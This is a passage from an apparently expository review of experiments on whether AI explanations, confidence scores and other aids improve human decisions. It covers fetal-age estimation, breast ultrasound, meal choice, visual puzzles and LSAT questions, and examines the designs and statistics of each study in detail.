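The averages hide large differences between clinicians. One clinician's agreement rate rose from 49% to 98% at stage 3, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. They wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Another clinician's agreement rate fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and they stopped revealing its predictions. For that clinician, the comparison between stages 2 and 3 largely measures the difference between working with the AI's estimate and working without it.

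Two others agreed with the model on every image at both stages, so an explanation could not have increased their agreement. One of them said that if the algorithm had proved accurate, that was "as much explanation as I need to use it confidently". In all, six of the ten became more accurate at stage 3 and four less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

Some of this spread must be ordinary inconsistency. If a clinician's error on the same image typically differs by 15 days from one day to another (an assumed figure, since nobody measured it), their average over 65 images will shift by about 2 days through chance alone. That could account for the four clinicians whose average moved by less than a day and a half, but not for the one who went from agreeing with the model on about 32 images to about 64. That clinician had clearly changed their approach. It is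 harder to know whether the explanation was the reason, because at the end of stage 2 everyone had answered questions about how much they trusted the model and how they were using it, and then had at least a day to think about it.

Nicolson and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted who benefited. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not, but clinicians who agreed more strongly that the explanations were helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74; the negative sign means higher ratings went with a larger fall in error). With ten people, that correlation is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.93 to −0.21). It also came from a search through many possible factors, which makes a strong result more likely to occur by chance.

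Nicolson and colleagues take the correlation to suggest that people knew when the explanations were helping them. But the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so almost anyone who moved closer to it would have improved. If people who liked the explanations also followed the model more, their errors would have fallen even if they had no idea which explanations were good. In either case, the rating can't be used to decide in advance who should get explanations, because people can only rate explanations after using them.

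### When following the AI counts as appropriate

For numerical estimates such as fetal age, Nicolson and colleagues judge the AI against the person's own first estimate. They ask two yes-or-no questions about each image:

relied on the AI: |revised estimate − AI estimate| < |first estimate − AI estimate|

AI was better: |AI estimate − true age| < |first estimate − true age|

Reliance is appropriate when a person moves towards a better estimate or does not move towards a worse one. Moving towards a worse estimate is overreliance, and failing to move towards a better one is underreliance.

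The invented sonographer first estimated 180 days, saw the AI's estimate of 200 and revised to 195. The revised estimate is closer to the AI's than the first one was, so the sonographer relied on the AI. If the true age was 198 days, the AI was off by 2 days and the first estimate by 18, so the reliance was appropriate. If the true age was 186 days, the AI was off by 14 days and the first estimate by 6, so the same revision was overreliance.

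This definition avoids choosing an arbitrary cutoff for a "correct" estimate, but it classifies some revisions strangely. Suppose the true age was 189 days, the AI estimated 200, and the sonographer revised from 180 to 190. The AI's error (11 days) was larger than that of the first estimate (9 days), so the revision counts as overreliance, even though it cut the sonographer's error to 1 day. Averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions is often sensible, yet this definition counts it as overreliance whenever the AI's estimate is even slightly worse. Nicolson and colleagues state that they are judging whether the reliance was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The size of the revision doesn't matter either, so going from 180 to 181 counts as relying on the AI just as much as going from 180 to 200.

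By this measure, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate at stage 2 and 69.2% at stage 3 (P = 0.3). It is hard to tell whether either figure is good. Someone who always adopted the AI's estimate would score well without exercising any judgement, because the AI was usually better. Someone who ignored the AI would also get some credit, because their estimates would vary from day to day and often land closer to the AI's by accident. These accidental shifts would tend to look appropriate, because an unusually bad first estimate is likely to be followed by a better one, which would be nearer to an accurate AI's estimate. Comparing the kinds of error is more useful. At stage 3, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance, so the clinicians' main mistake was still to give the AI too little weight.

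### How much the null result rules out

Nicolson and colleagues compared the average errors at stages 2 and 3 with a t-test for independent groups, as though a different ten people had done each stage. This test counts differences in skill between clinicians as noise, so the comparison loses the main advantage of having the same ten people at both stages.

The fetal-age paper lists each clinician's change in error, so it is easy to run a paired test instead of the independent one. Error fell by an average of 1.4 days, and the standard deviation of the changes was 4.3 days. The paired test gives a P value of about 0.35, compared with 0.6 from the independent test. Neither result is statistically significant, but the paired test estimates the effect more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days.

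That is still a wide interval for this task. At stage 2 the clinicians' average error was 15.7 days and the model's was 9.4, so a clinician with average results who adopted the model's estimates would have reduced their error by 6.3 days. The study is therefore compatible both with an explanation that closed about 70% of that gap and with one that did some harm. With ten people whose responses varied this much, the study had a good chance of detecting an average improvement only if it was 4 days or more. The result is much weaker evidence against explanations than the 2024 melanoma result, where the interval excluded any large gain in accuracy.

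Confidence was the only measure in the table that rose significantly at the last step. Among clinicians who had found the explanations helpful, ratings spread out, with more 2s and 4s and fewer 3s. Nicolson and colleagues think these clinicians may have been using the explanations to judge which of their estimates were reliable. They suggest the other clinicians may have been more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. But the clinicians who found the explanations helpful were also on their third round, and the study had no group that did a third round without explanations.

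## Breast ultrasound and parallel decision aids: comparing kinds of support

In the experiments on tumours, melanomas and fetal age, people saw either the whole explanation or none of it. A hospital buying such a system has more options, such as showing the AI's diagnosis alone, adding a probability, or marking the suspicious area on the image. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested several such displays with 28 clinicians in the United States. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) used the same experiment to examine the probabilities more closely.

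Seventeen of the clinicians were radiologists, five were oncologists and six had other roles in breast cancer care. They classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as showing healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant tumour. They judged ten images without AI, then ten with the AI's diagnosis. For the next ten, the screen added the AI's probability for each of the three diagnoses, and for the ten after that, the estimated location of any tumour. For the last ten, it also divided the marked location into areas of high and low confidence. Everyone went through the five levels in this order. The AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

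### Results relative to the prediction alone

Rezaeian and colleagues compared each richer display with the plain diagnosis. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the first column (P < 0.05).

| | Prediction alone | Probabilities added | Location added | Confidence areas added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.6% | 74.1% | 66.3%* | 66.8%* |
| Trust in the suggestion | 3.03 | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.89 |
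| Agreement with the suggestion | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.26 | 3.08* |
| Time per image (prediction alone = 100) | 100 | 121 | 103 | 155* |
| How understandable the suggestions were | 3.18 | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.71* |

Accuracy was about 7 points lower at each of the two richest levels (P = 0.005 and 0.009), or roughly seven-tenths of an image per clinician. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the P values, run from about 2 to 12 points. The fall in agreement at the richest level (P = 0.048) is much weaker evidence, because the first paper made 18 such comparisons and about one would reach significance by chance.

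Accuracy was significantly higher at all four AI levels than without AI. The same data can therefore support the claim that explainable AI improved diagnosis or the claim that explanations made it worse, depending on the baseline. Reviews of the field don't always distinguish between these comparisons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects of explainable AI, though 5.2 of those 6 points came before any surgeon had seen a heatmap.

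The same review found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, but they did not in this experiment. Trust did rise by 0.75 to 0.94 points from a rating the clinicians gave beforehand, but that rating was about AI in their field generally and the later ones were about particular suggestions, so the rise is hard to interpret.

### When agreeing counts as a diagnosis

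At the unaided level, clinicians chose a diagnosis for each image. At the AI levels, they rated their agreement with the AI on a five-point scale. If the rating was below neutral, a box opened for their own diagnosis. If it was above neutral, Rezaeian and colleagues recorded the AI's diagnosis as the clinician's.

Nobody committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so a switch rate can't be calculated. Disagreeing also took an extra step, which may have made busy people more likely to agree. Someone who agreed every time would have scored exactly what the AI scored on those ten images, so accuracy at these levels depends heavily on how often the AI was right.

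Rezaeian and colleagues don't explain how they scored neutral ratings. These may have been common, because average agreement was only about 3.2 on a scale where clinicians had to give their own diagnosis if their rating was below 3. If neutral ratings counted as wrong answers, a display that left clinicians undecided would lower the measured accuracy even if nobody made a worse diagnosis.

### Fifty images in a fixed order

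The sonographers in the fetal-age study judged the same 65 images at every stage, so changes in their error were at least measured on the same images. Rezaeian and colleagues instead compare average scores from blocks of ten images. As in a new-case design, these averages can't show how much an explanation changes the answer of someone who has already responded after seeing the prediction.

The displays also came in a fixed order, with the location markings always on images 31 to 40 and the confidence areas on images 41 to 50. By then the clinicians had more practice with the AI, which would make rich explanations look helpful, and were possibly tired, which would make them look harmful. There is little sign of fatigue in the clinicians' ratings. They found the later levels no more mentally demanding than the first AI level, and if anything slightly less. They reported more stress when the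 location appeared, by 0.39 points (P = 0.015), but stress was not significantly raised at the richest level.

A bigger worry is that neither paper reports whether the clinicians saw the same ten images at each level or ten new ones, or how many of the AI's diagnoses were right at each level. Suppose the images were new, and the AI was right on eight of the ten shown with the plain prediction but seven of the ten shown with locations. Clinicians who mostly followed the AI would lose up to 10 points of accuracy even if the location markings had no effect. An AI that is right 81% of the time will often get one or two more images right in one random set of ten than in another. If all 28 clinicians saw the same sets, averaging their results wouldn't remove this difference.

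Something like this may have happened. When the location appeared, accuracy fell by 7 points, but agreement with the AI did not fall and decisions took no longer. If the images and the AI's diagnoses had been the same as before, clinicians would have had to agree less with its correct diagnoses and more with its wrong ones, in amounts that cancelled out. That is possible, since a misplaced box could make a wrong diagnosis look convincing, but a simpler explanation would be that the AI made more mistakes on this set of images.

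At the richest level, the change in decision time, at least, is easier to attribute to the display. Decisions took 55% longer, and two grades of shading plausibly take a while to understand. A stronger design would have rotated the order of the displays and the sets of images, or had some clinicians use the plain prediction for all 40 AI images.

A later paper, *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis* (Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues, 2026), adds interviews with 11 of the 28 clinicians. It concludes only that explanations did not significantly improve trust or performance. The design supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that explanations reduced accuracy.

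### High and low confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely a diagnosis is to be right. If the estimate is reasonably accurate, a clinician can use it to decide when to examine a case more closely. The score gives no reasons for the diagnosis, so it is a different kind of support from a heatmap or a set of similar cases, although researchers often call all of them explanations.

In the second paper, Rezaeian and colleagues classified every image shown with probabilities as high confidence if the highest of the three was at least 90%, and as low confidence otherwise. They then compared both groups with the images from the prediction-only level, which were shown without probabilities.

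With low scores, clinicians trusted the suggestion less (by 0.16 points, P = 0.023), agreed with it less (by 0.19, P = 0.005) and took about 50% longer (P = 0.009). With high scores, none of these changed significantly. Trust rose by 0.10 points (P = 0.17), so the abstract's statement that high scores "substantially increased trust" does not match the results. The statement remains in the journal version by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026).

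The caution with low scores is what a designer would hope for, but the scores may not have caused it. An AI tends to be unsure about images that are hard to read, and clinicians would probably hesitate over those images even without a score. The comparison group mixes easy and hard images, so some of the difference between "low score" and "no score" must come from the difficulty of the images. Showing the same image to some clinicians with its score and to others without it would show whether the score causes the caution.

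The abstract also states that high scores led to overreliance and reduced accuracy. The published numbers behind this can't be right as printed:

| | Change in accuracy | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores | −8.7 points | 0.675 |
| High scores | −1.5 points | 0.020 |

The two groups of images were of similar size, so a drop of 8.7 points can't be far from significant if a drop of 1.5 points is significant. Two entries have probably been swapped, either the P values or the changes in accuracy. If the P values were swapped, accuracy fell on the low-score images and the abstract is wrong. If the changes in accuracy were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on the high-score images and the abstract is right.

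The first paper's averages favour the second reading, which is also the abstract's. For trust, agreement and time, the results by level are consistent with the results by score if about 56% of the scored images had low scores. With that share, the overall drop would be 4.7 points if the large drop was on the high-score images, and 5.5 if it was on the low-score images. The actual average drop over the three levels was 4.5 points, which is closer to the first estimate. The two estimates differ only slightly, so this is weak evidence.

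Even so, the data don't establish "overreliance". On that reading, clinicians were right on about 65% of the images where the AI was confident and 72% of those where it was not. This is odd, because an AI should usually be right more often when it is confident. Perhaps the AI made several confident mistakes on these particular images and the clinicians followed them. Rezaeian and colleagues don't report how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong, which would be needed to show this.

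### Six aids for choosing a meal

Another way to compare kinds of support is to give each kind to different people at the same point in the task. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) did this in an online experiment with 108 people who had no medical expertise in diabetes. Participants looked at 20 pairs of meal photographs and chose the meal in each pair that would better keep blood sugar stable in a person with type 2 diabetes. Chen and colleagues worked out the correct answers from the share of calories from protein, fat and carbohydrate, which is not easy to judge from a photograph.

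Participants chose alone in phase 1, saw the AI's choice in phase 2, and received an additional aid in phase 3, with a chance to revise. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 18 people to each of six aids:

- a short written explanation of the AI's choice;
- the photographs with each food outlined and labelled;
- the AI's confidence, next to an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right;
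- a request to enter their confidence in themselves and in the AI;
- questions about how the meals would affect blood sugar;
- a bar chart of how often the AI and the participant had been right so far.

The order in which people worked through the phases is not entirely clear. Chen and colleagues write that each question went through all three phases in order, but they calculated the estimates in the confidence arm from 20 choices made in phase 2, which suggests that people finished a whole phase before starting the next.

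In phase 2, participants started out disagreeing with the AI in 684 of 2,160 answers and switched to its choice in 294, a switch rate of 43%. They switched in 46% of disagreements when the AI was wrong (94 of 203) and 42% when it was right (200 of 481). The neurosurgeons had been much more selective, at 16% and 38%. Chen and colleagues conclude that people follow the AI even when it is wrong, which the counts support. But the counts combine all six arms, and one of them looks very strange:

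| Aid in phase 3 | Answers changed, phase 2 | Answers changed, phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Labelled photographs | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Confidence levels | 18.3% | 3.3% |
| Entering own confidence ratings | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| Questions | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Bar chart of past performance | 45.6% | 39.4% |

People in the bar-chart arm changed 46% of their answers between phases 1 and 2, although nobody had seen an aid yet and the arms should have behaved alike. They account for 164 of the 375 changes in the whole experiment. If the answers recorded in the two phases had come from unrelated questions, about 45% would have gone from right to wrong or the reverse. The similarity between these rates may point to a recording error in this arm, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. Without such an error, the switch rates could look quite different.

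Chen and colleagues describe the last column as the change since phase 1. Taken literally, this would mean nearly everyone in the confidence arm who switched in phase 2 had switched back by phase 3. The column more likely counts changes between phases 2 and 3, and is interpreted that way in the rest of this section. Chen and colleagues also treat a significant difference between the two columns as an increase in "engagement", although in every such case people changed fewer answers in phase 3 than in phase 2.

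### Written reasons and confidence levels

To study reliance, Chen and colleagues measured how much more often people followed the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, and compared phase 3 with phase 2. They report that written explanations produced a small, non-significant improvement and confidence levels a significant one, but they give no figures for either.

This is not yet evidence that confidence levels work better than written reasons. Chen and colleagues tested each arm separately against its own phase 2, and effects of similar size can easily produce a significant result in one arm and a non-significant result in the other. Showing a difference requires testing one arm directly against the other, which they did only for the questionnaires at the end. They also chose 18 people per arm because that is enough to detect a very large effect (a correlation of 0.60), so the study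 could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the written explanations.

The confidence arm also changed very few answers in phase 3, about 12 of 360, or half as many as the written-explanation arm. For so few changes to produce a significant improvement, nearly all of them would have to be from wrong to right. This could have happened because of how Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's chance of being right. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the participant's 20 choices from phase 2 with the correct answers, and also the correct answer to the question at hand. Since the experiment had only 20 questions, the model could probably detect whether the participant had just got this one wrong. A low estimate may then have tipped the participant off. This information wouldn't be available in real use, where the correct answer isn't known.

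So the result may have little to do with the AI's own confidence. One participant in this arm expressed a reasonable doubt: "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level."

The accuracy results don't settle the matter. Accuracy improved significantly with confidence levels (P = 0.004), but that gain is subject to the same problem. Chen and colleagues report another significant gain (P = 0.018), which they attribute to the labelled photographs in the results section and to the written explanations in the discussion. They also report in one place that the AI's questions improved the match between reliance and the AI's correctness, and in another that the questions reduced it.

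Average trust ratings fell in all six arms, by 0.2 to 0.8 points out of 7, whereas they had risen in the breast cancer experiment. Both experiments compared people's opinion of AI in general with their opinion of one particular system, so the direction of the change probably depends mostly on what people expected beforehand.

### What the parallel arms rule out

In the breast cancer experiment, clinicians always saw tumour locations in the fourth block of images, whereas everyone in phase 3 of the meal experiment was answering for the third time, whichever aid they had. If people with labelled photographs change more answers than people with written explanations, practice, fatigue and being asked a third time can't explain the difference, because these were the same for both groups. Random assignment also means that the groups should differ only by chance in who was in them, although with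 18 people those differences can be large. In phase 2, for example, before any aid appeared, people in the confidence arm changed their answers two and a half times as often as those who would later enter their own confidence ratings.

The arms differed in more than the aid, however. The AI was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 answers, an average of 4.5 per participant. If everyone had received the same advice on the same 20 pairs, that average would be a whole number. Chen and colleagues worded the prompts differently for different aids, so the AI may have recommended different meals in different arms.

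This design can't establish whether any aid was better than none, because it had no control arm in which participants were simply asked again. The closest was the arm that entered confidence ratings, since those participants learned nothing further about the meals or the AI. They changed about 2 of their 360 answers in phase 3. People with labelled photographs changed about 39, though the two groups had changed answers at fairly similar rates in phase 2. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 15, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. It therefore seems that being asked a third time led hardly anyone to change an answer, and that the photographs caused most of the changes in the photograph arm.

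This is some of the more encouraging evidence that an explanation can change decisions by itself, but only if the last column counts changes since phase 2 and participants in the confidence-rating arm can be treated as having received nothing. Writing down how sure you are could make you less willing to change your mind, in which case a plain third question would have produced more than two changes. One participant in that arm said they "had already made my mind up by the third phase". A changed answer also isn't necessarily a better one, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the labelled photographs improved accuracy or had no effect on it.

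## Visual puzzles and law-school questions: one research group, two designs

The meal experiment combined stages and separate groups in one design, while Cohen and colleagues used them in separate experiments. They ran a staged experiment on visual puzzles, then a separate-group trial on the same kind of puzzle, and then a separate-group trial on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Written explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy on the puzzles but raised it by 24 points on the LSAT questions.

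The participants in all three studies were university students with a background in science or technology. They earned 10 shekels for every correct answer.

### Three answers to each puzzle

The puzzles came from RAVEN, a large collection modelled on a classic intelligence test. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules, such as adding a dot with each panel from left to right, and the solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight options. Twenty-seven master's students worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles, one with heatmaps and one with written rationales. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

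The heatmaps came from DCNet, a neural network trained on RAVEN puzzles. To make one, Cohen and colleagues covered a small square of a panel, recorded how much the network's score for its chosen answer changed, moved the square along and repeated the process:

importance of a region = |score with nothing covered − score with the region covered|

The heatmap coloured the regions with the largest changes. Because the formula ignores the direction of a change, a bright patch could mark a region that supported the answer or one that counted against it. A heatmap also can't express the rule a solver needs, such as "each row adds a dot".

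The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in early 2025. The researchers asked it for the best option and three or four lines of logic. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers included the counts in those prompts. In each block, the same model produced both the prediction and the explanation. This is realistic, but any difference between heatmaps and rationales could also be due to differences between DCNet and Claude.

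| | Alone | With the prediction | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction raised accuracy by about 13 points. The explanation raised confidence but not accuracy.

### The four-disagreement rule

Each block had up to eight puzzles but ended as soon as the student's first answer had differed from the AI's on four of them. The count restarted in the second block. Cohen and colleagues wanted enough disagreements to study without tiring people out. Over two blocks, the 27 students could produce at most 216 disagreements. The supplementary analyses cover 206, so at least 44 of the 54 blocks must have reached four disagreements.

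The number of puzzles a student saw therefore depended on their answers. A student who disagreed with the AI on the first four puzzles never saw the other four, so the later puzzles in a block went mostly to students who had agreed with the AI earlier. As a result, an average over every puzzle attempted would be hard to interpret.

The accuracy figures in the table probably cover only the puzzles on which the student and the AI initially disagreed, although they look like averages over all the puzzles. In the 206 disagreements, students were right 103 times (50.0%) after seeing the prediction, and their accuracy after the explanation was 48.5%. The table gives 49.8% and 48.8%. You would expect differences this small if the table's figures are averages of the students' individual scores. Including puzzles on which the student and the AI agreed from the start should make the figures noticeably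 higher, because two solvers who independently pick the same one of eight options are usually both right.

If that is correct, 37.0% is how often the students were right when the AI disagreed with them, and their unaided accuracy over all the puzzles was probably higher.

The benefit of the prediction also shrinks when it is averaged over all the puzzles. Going from 37.0% to 50.0% correct on 206 answers means about 27 more correct answers. The students attempted between 206 and 432 puzzles, and the prediction gave them little reason to change answers that already agreed with the AI's. The overall gain was therefore between 6 and 13 percentage points.

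The figures also show why a stated accuracy of 76% can mislead. Each question had one right answer, so if the students were right in 37% of their disagreements with the AI, the AI was right in at most 63% of them. An AI's overall accuracy overstates how often it is right in disagreements, because the overall figure includes the easy cases where the user would have agreed with it anyway.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoid this confusion by reporting the two kinds of figure separately. In their study, 400 people answered LSAT questions, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Accuracy across all the answers rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. They calculated reliance only on the 87% of answers where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

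None of this affects the comparison between the second and third stages of the puzzle study, which uses the same trials at both. If anything, restricting it to disagreements makes it a better test, since these are the cases where an explanation has something to change. After the explanation, the students had about three fewer correct answers out of 206. The size of effect this result can rule out depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If, to use invented numbers, 10 answers changed from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 percentage points worse to 3 better. That interval doesn't account for each student having given several answers.

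Explanations could still have a useful effect despite an average near zero, if they helped people when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Cohen and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference between the two situations. They advise caution about the result, and with 27 students the test could detect only a very large difference.

### Confidence before and after

Students were more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were less confident in their own first answer. When they had given their first answer the lowest confidence rating, they adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% at the highest rating.

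This is sensible behaviour if people are confident about the puzzles they answered correctly. But confidence can also lead people to keep wrong answers, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, the association doesn't show that the students relied on the AI appropriately. It does suggest that by the third stage, most of the unsure students had already switched, and many of those left for the explanation to persuade had been confident from the beginning.

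The small rise in confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81, has at least two possible explanations. The explanation may have made the students feel that they understood the answer, or they may have become more comfortable with a decision by making it again. There was no control in which students were asked again without seeing an explanation, so we can't tell which. If the confidence ratings come from the same disagreements as the accuracy figures, the second stage was also a slightly unusual baseline, because the students had just seen the AI contradict them.

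Either way, the extra confidence didn't correspond to extra accuracy. More worryingly, Bo and colleagues found that on their LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they had chosen wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they had chosen correctly (P = 0.02).

### The puzzles again, in separate groups

For the second study, Cohen and colleagues recruited 100 students and divided them into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and one saw only the AI's prediction. The other three saw the prediction with, respectively, a written rationale, a heatmap, and the AI's probability for each of the eight options. Each student answered ten puzzles. In every group with AI support, the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

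Students who saw the prediction did substantially better than students alone. None of the three additions produced a significant further gain. Of the three groups that received them, the probability group had the highest accuracy and most often got the right answer when the AI was wrong. The rationale group did so least often, although it often agreed with the AI when the AI was right. None of these differences was significant, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

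This agrees with the staged study, and nobody here had committed to an answer before seeing the explanation. But the groups didn't all see the same puzzles or get answers from the same model. To hold the AI's accuracy at 60% without altering its answers, the researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each kind of support. The rationale group saw puzzles Claude had answered, the heatmap and probability groups saw puzzles DCNet had answered, and the prediction-only group saw five from each. Random assignment doesn't even out differences between puzzle sets, so if Claude's set was harder for people, a helpful rationale could look useless.

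The groups were also small, and Cohen and colleagues did no power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. With 20 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. On ten questions, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the study would probably have missed any difference under 14 points, or nearly one and a half puzzles out of ten. Correcting for several comparisons raises that threshold. The study therefore can't rule out that a rationale improved accuracy by 8 or 10 points, which would be well worth having.

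The 20 students who saw the AI's probabilities seem to have got less out of them than they could have. The researchers calculated how these students would have scored if the AI's answer had replaced theirs whenever the AI's top option led the second by more than 10 percentage points. This crude rule scored higher than any real group, though it was only applied to existing answers and not tested as a working system.

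### Law-school questions

The third study used ten LSAT questions, each a short argument with four possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the predictions, and again six were right and four wrong. Eighty students, 20 per group, saw the prediction alone or with one of three additions. No group answered without a prediction, so the study can't show whether the prediction itself helped.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with correct predictions | Recovery from wrong predictions |
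|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With GPT-5's rationales | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The recovery rate is the share of the AI's wrong predictions on which the student gave the correct answer. Rejecting the AI's answer and then picking another wrong one doesn't count. The name suggests that students first went wrong and then recovered, but here they answered only once, so the rate includes anyone who would have known the answer anyway. Since the AI was right on six questions out of ten, the last two columns determine the first:

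accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with correct predictions + 0.4 × recovery rate

For the rationale group, that is 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%. By the same formula, 16 points of the 24-point gain over the prediction alone came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and 8 came from getting more questions right where the AI was wrong.

The rationale group was significantly more accurate than every other group (P < 0.001) and was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Small samples are unlikely to explain a gain this large. The improvement in both columns is also unusual, because explanations more often make people accept the AI's answers whether they are right or wrong, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports for written explanations of both correct and incorrect answers.

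The evidence on recovery is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper gives the same test result for both (H = 22.30, a measure of how far the groups differ). Two different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one of them is probably a copying error. The rates can still be compared directly. When the AI was wrong, students with rationales were right on 38 of 80 occasions, and students with only the prediction were right on 22 of 80. If all those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from about 5 to 35 points.

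But they aren't independent, because they involve only four questions. The rationale group's advantage was 16 correct answers, and since 20 people in each group answered each question, a single rationale that gave away the right answer could have accounted for most of them. Even in this group, students answered incorrectly in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

### Expert reasons and GPT-5's reasons

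The expert explanations were also written arguments about the same questions, yet they helped much less. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had prepared them for an earlier experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They took the explanations of correct answers from a commercial preparation book and shortened them to two sentences at most. The book had no explanations for the wrong options, so they wrote an argument supporting each one. When the AI was wrong, the expert explanation had therefore been written to make its wrong answer sound right.

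GPT-5, by contrast, was prompted to write one or two sentences on each of the four options and how it related to the argument, and Cohen and colleagues showed the output unedited. A student could therefore compare GPT-5's comment on its chosen answer with its comments on the others. When GPT-5 had chosen wrongly, its comment on the correct option may sometimes have been good enough to reveal the mistake. This could explain the better recovery, though nobody tested it by showing students only the comment on the chosen answer.

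The earlier experiment counts somewhat against the idea that covering more options is enough. With about 100 people per group, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's top answer or its top two had no significant benefit on LSAT questions over showing the AI's prediction and confidence. But their second explanation also argued for an option, whereas GPT-5 could write that an option was bad.

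### Why the results differed

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal reasons are better suited to verbal problems than to visual ones. A student can check a sentence about an LSAT argument against the text of the argument. To check a sentence about a visual puzzle, the student has to find the shapes it refers to and follow the pattern it describes across the grid, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

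*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea most directly. In the study, 204 people answered 15 questions, read a rationale for each and answered again. Some got verbal logic problems and others got RAVEN-style puzzles. Within each task, some read the rationale as text, and others saw the same content as an argument map, a diagram with claims in boxes and lines showing which claims support or oppose others. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

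Explanations worked better when they were in a different medium from the problem. On verbal problems, people given diagrams followed wrong rationales less often than people given text, by 14 points (P = 0.033), and corrected them more often, by 13 points (P = 0.040). On the visual puzzles, people given diagrams corrected wrong rationales less often, by 23 points (P < 0.001).

Wang and colleagues attribute this to structure. An argument map shows how the steps of a logical argument depend on each other, which is what people need to check in a verbal problem. For a puzzle, the map is an abstract diagram that the reader must connect to a different picture. This explanation is sensible, but it differs from "words for words, pictures for pictures", and they arrived at it after seeing the results. They had expected diagrams to help less on the puzzles, but not to do harm. Their experiment also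 didn't include the obvious visual explanation, which would mark the relevant shapes and changes on the puzzle itself. About a quarter of the people who read text rationales for the puzzles asked for something like this.

The experiment has no group without a rationale, so it can't show whether text helped with the puzzles or just did less harm than the diagrams. It does show that the effect of a format can reverse between tasks. It was also better able to detect such effects than the LSAT study, which had 80 people in four groups. Wang and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 171 people in four groups to detect a medium-sized effect.

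The different models may also explain the contrast between puzzles and LSAT questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed help counting shapes, while GPT-5 was working with text, which language models handle well. Fixing both at six correct answers out of ten equalizes their accuracy but not the quality of their reasons. A model can pick the right panel but describe the pattern badly, which gives a student who notices a reason to reject a correct answer. The prompts also differed, since Claude had to justify only its preferred option while GPT-5 had to discuss all four.

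The staged procedure is a less likely cause of the contrast. Only the puzzles had a staged version, but written reasons brought no significant gain in the separate-group puzzle trial either, so the contrast remains when both tasks use the same design. GPT-5's rationales might still have helped less at a third stage. The LSAT students saw the prediction and the rationale before giving any answer, and a student who had already considered the question twice might have been harder to persuade. The LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues doesn't test this, because it asked for a first answer but then showed the AI's answer and reasons together.

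Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate these causes, because the task, the model, the explanations and the AI's probabilities all changed together. An experiment could separate them by having one model explain both kinds of problem under the same instructions, with a prediction-only group for each. A good result for the puzzles would then suggest that the problem had been Claude's rationales rather than the puzzles themselves, and a poor result would suggest the reverse.

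## Contracts and other practical tasks: whether people use the explanation before revising

An explanation can only help people who read it. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think before accepting a prediction, using a task close to real legal work. Participants read a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that limits what the parties may reveal, and judged whether it supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement.

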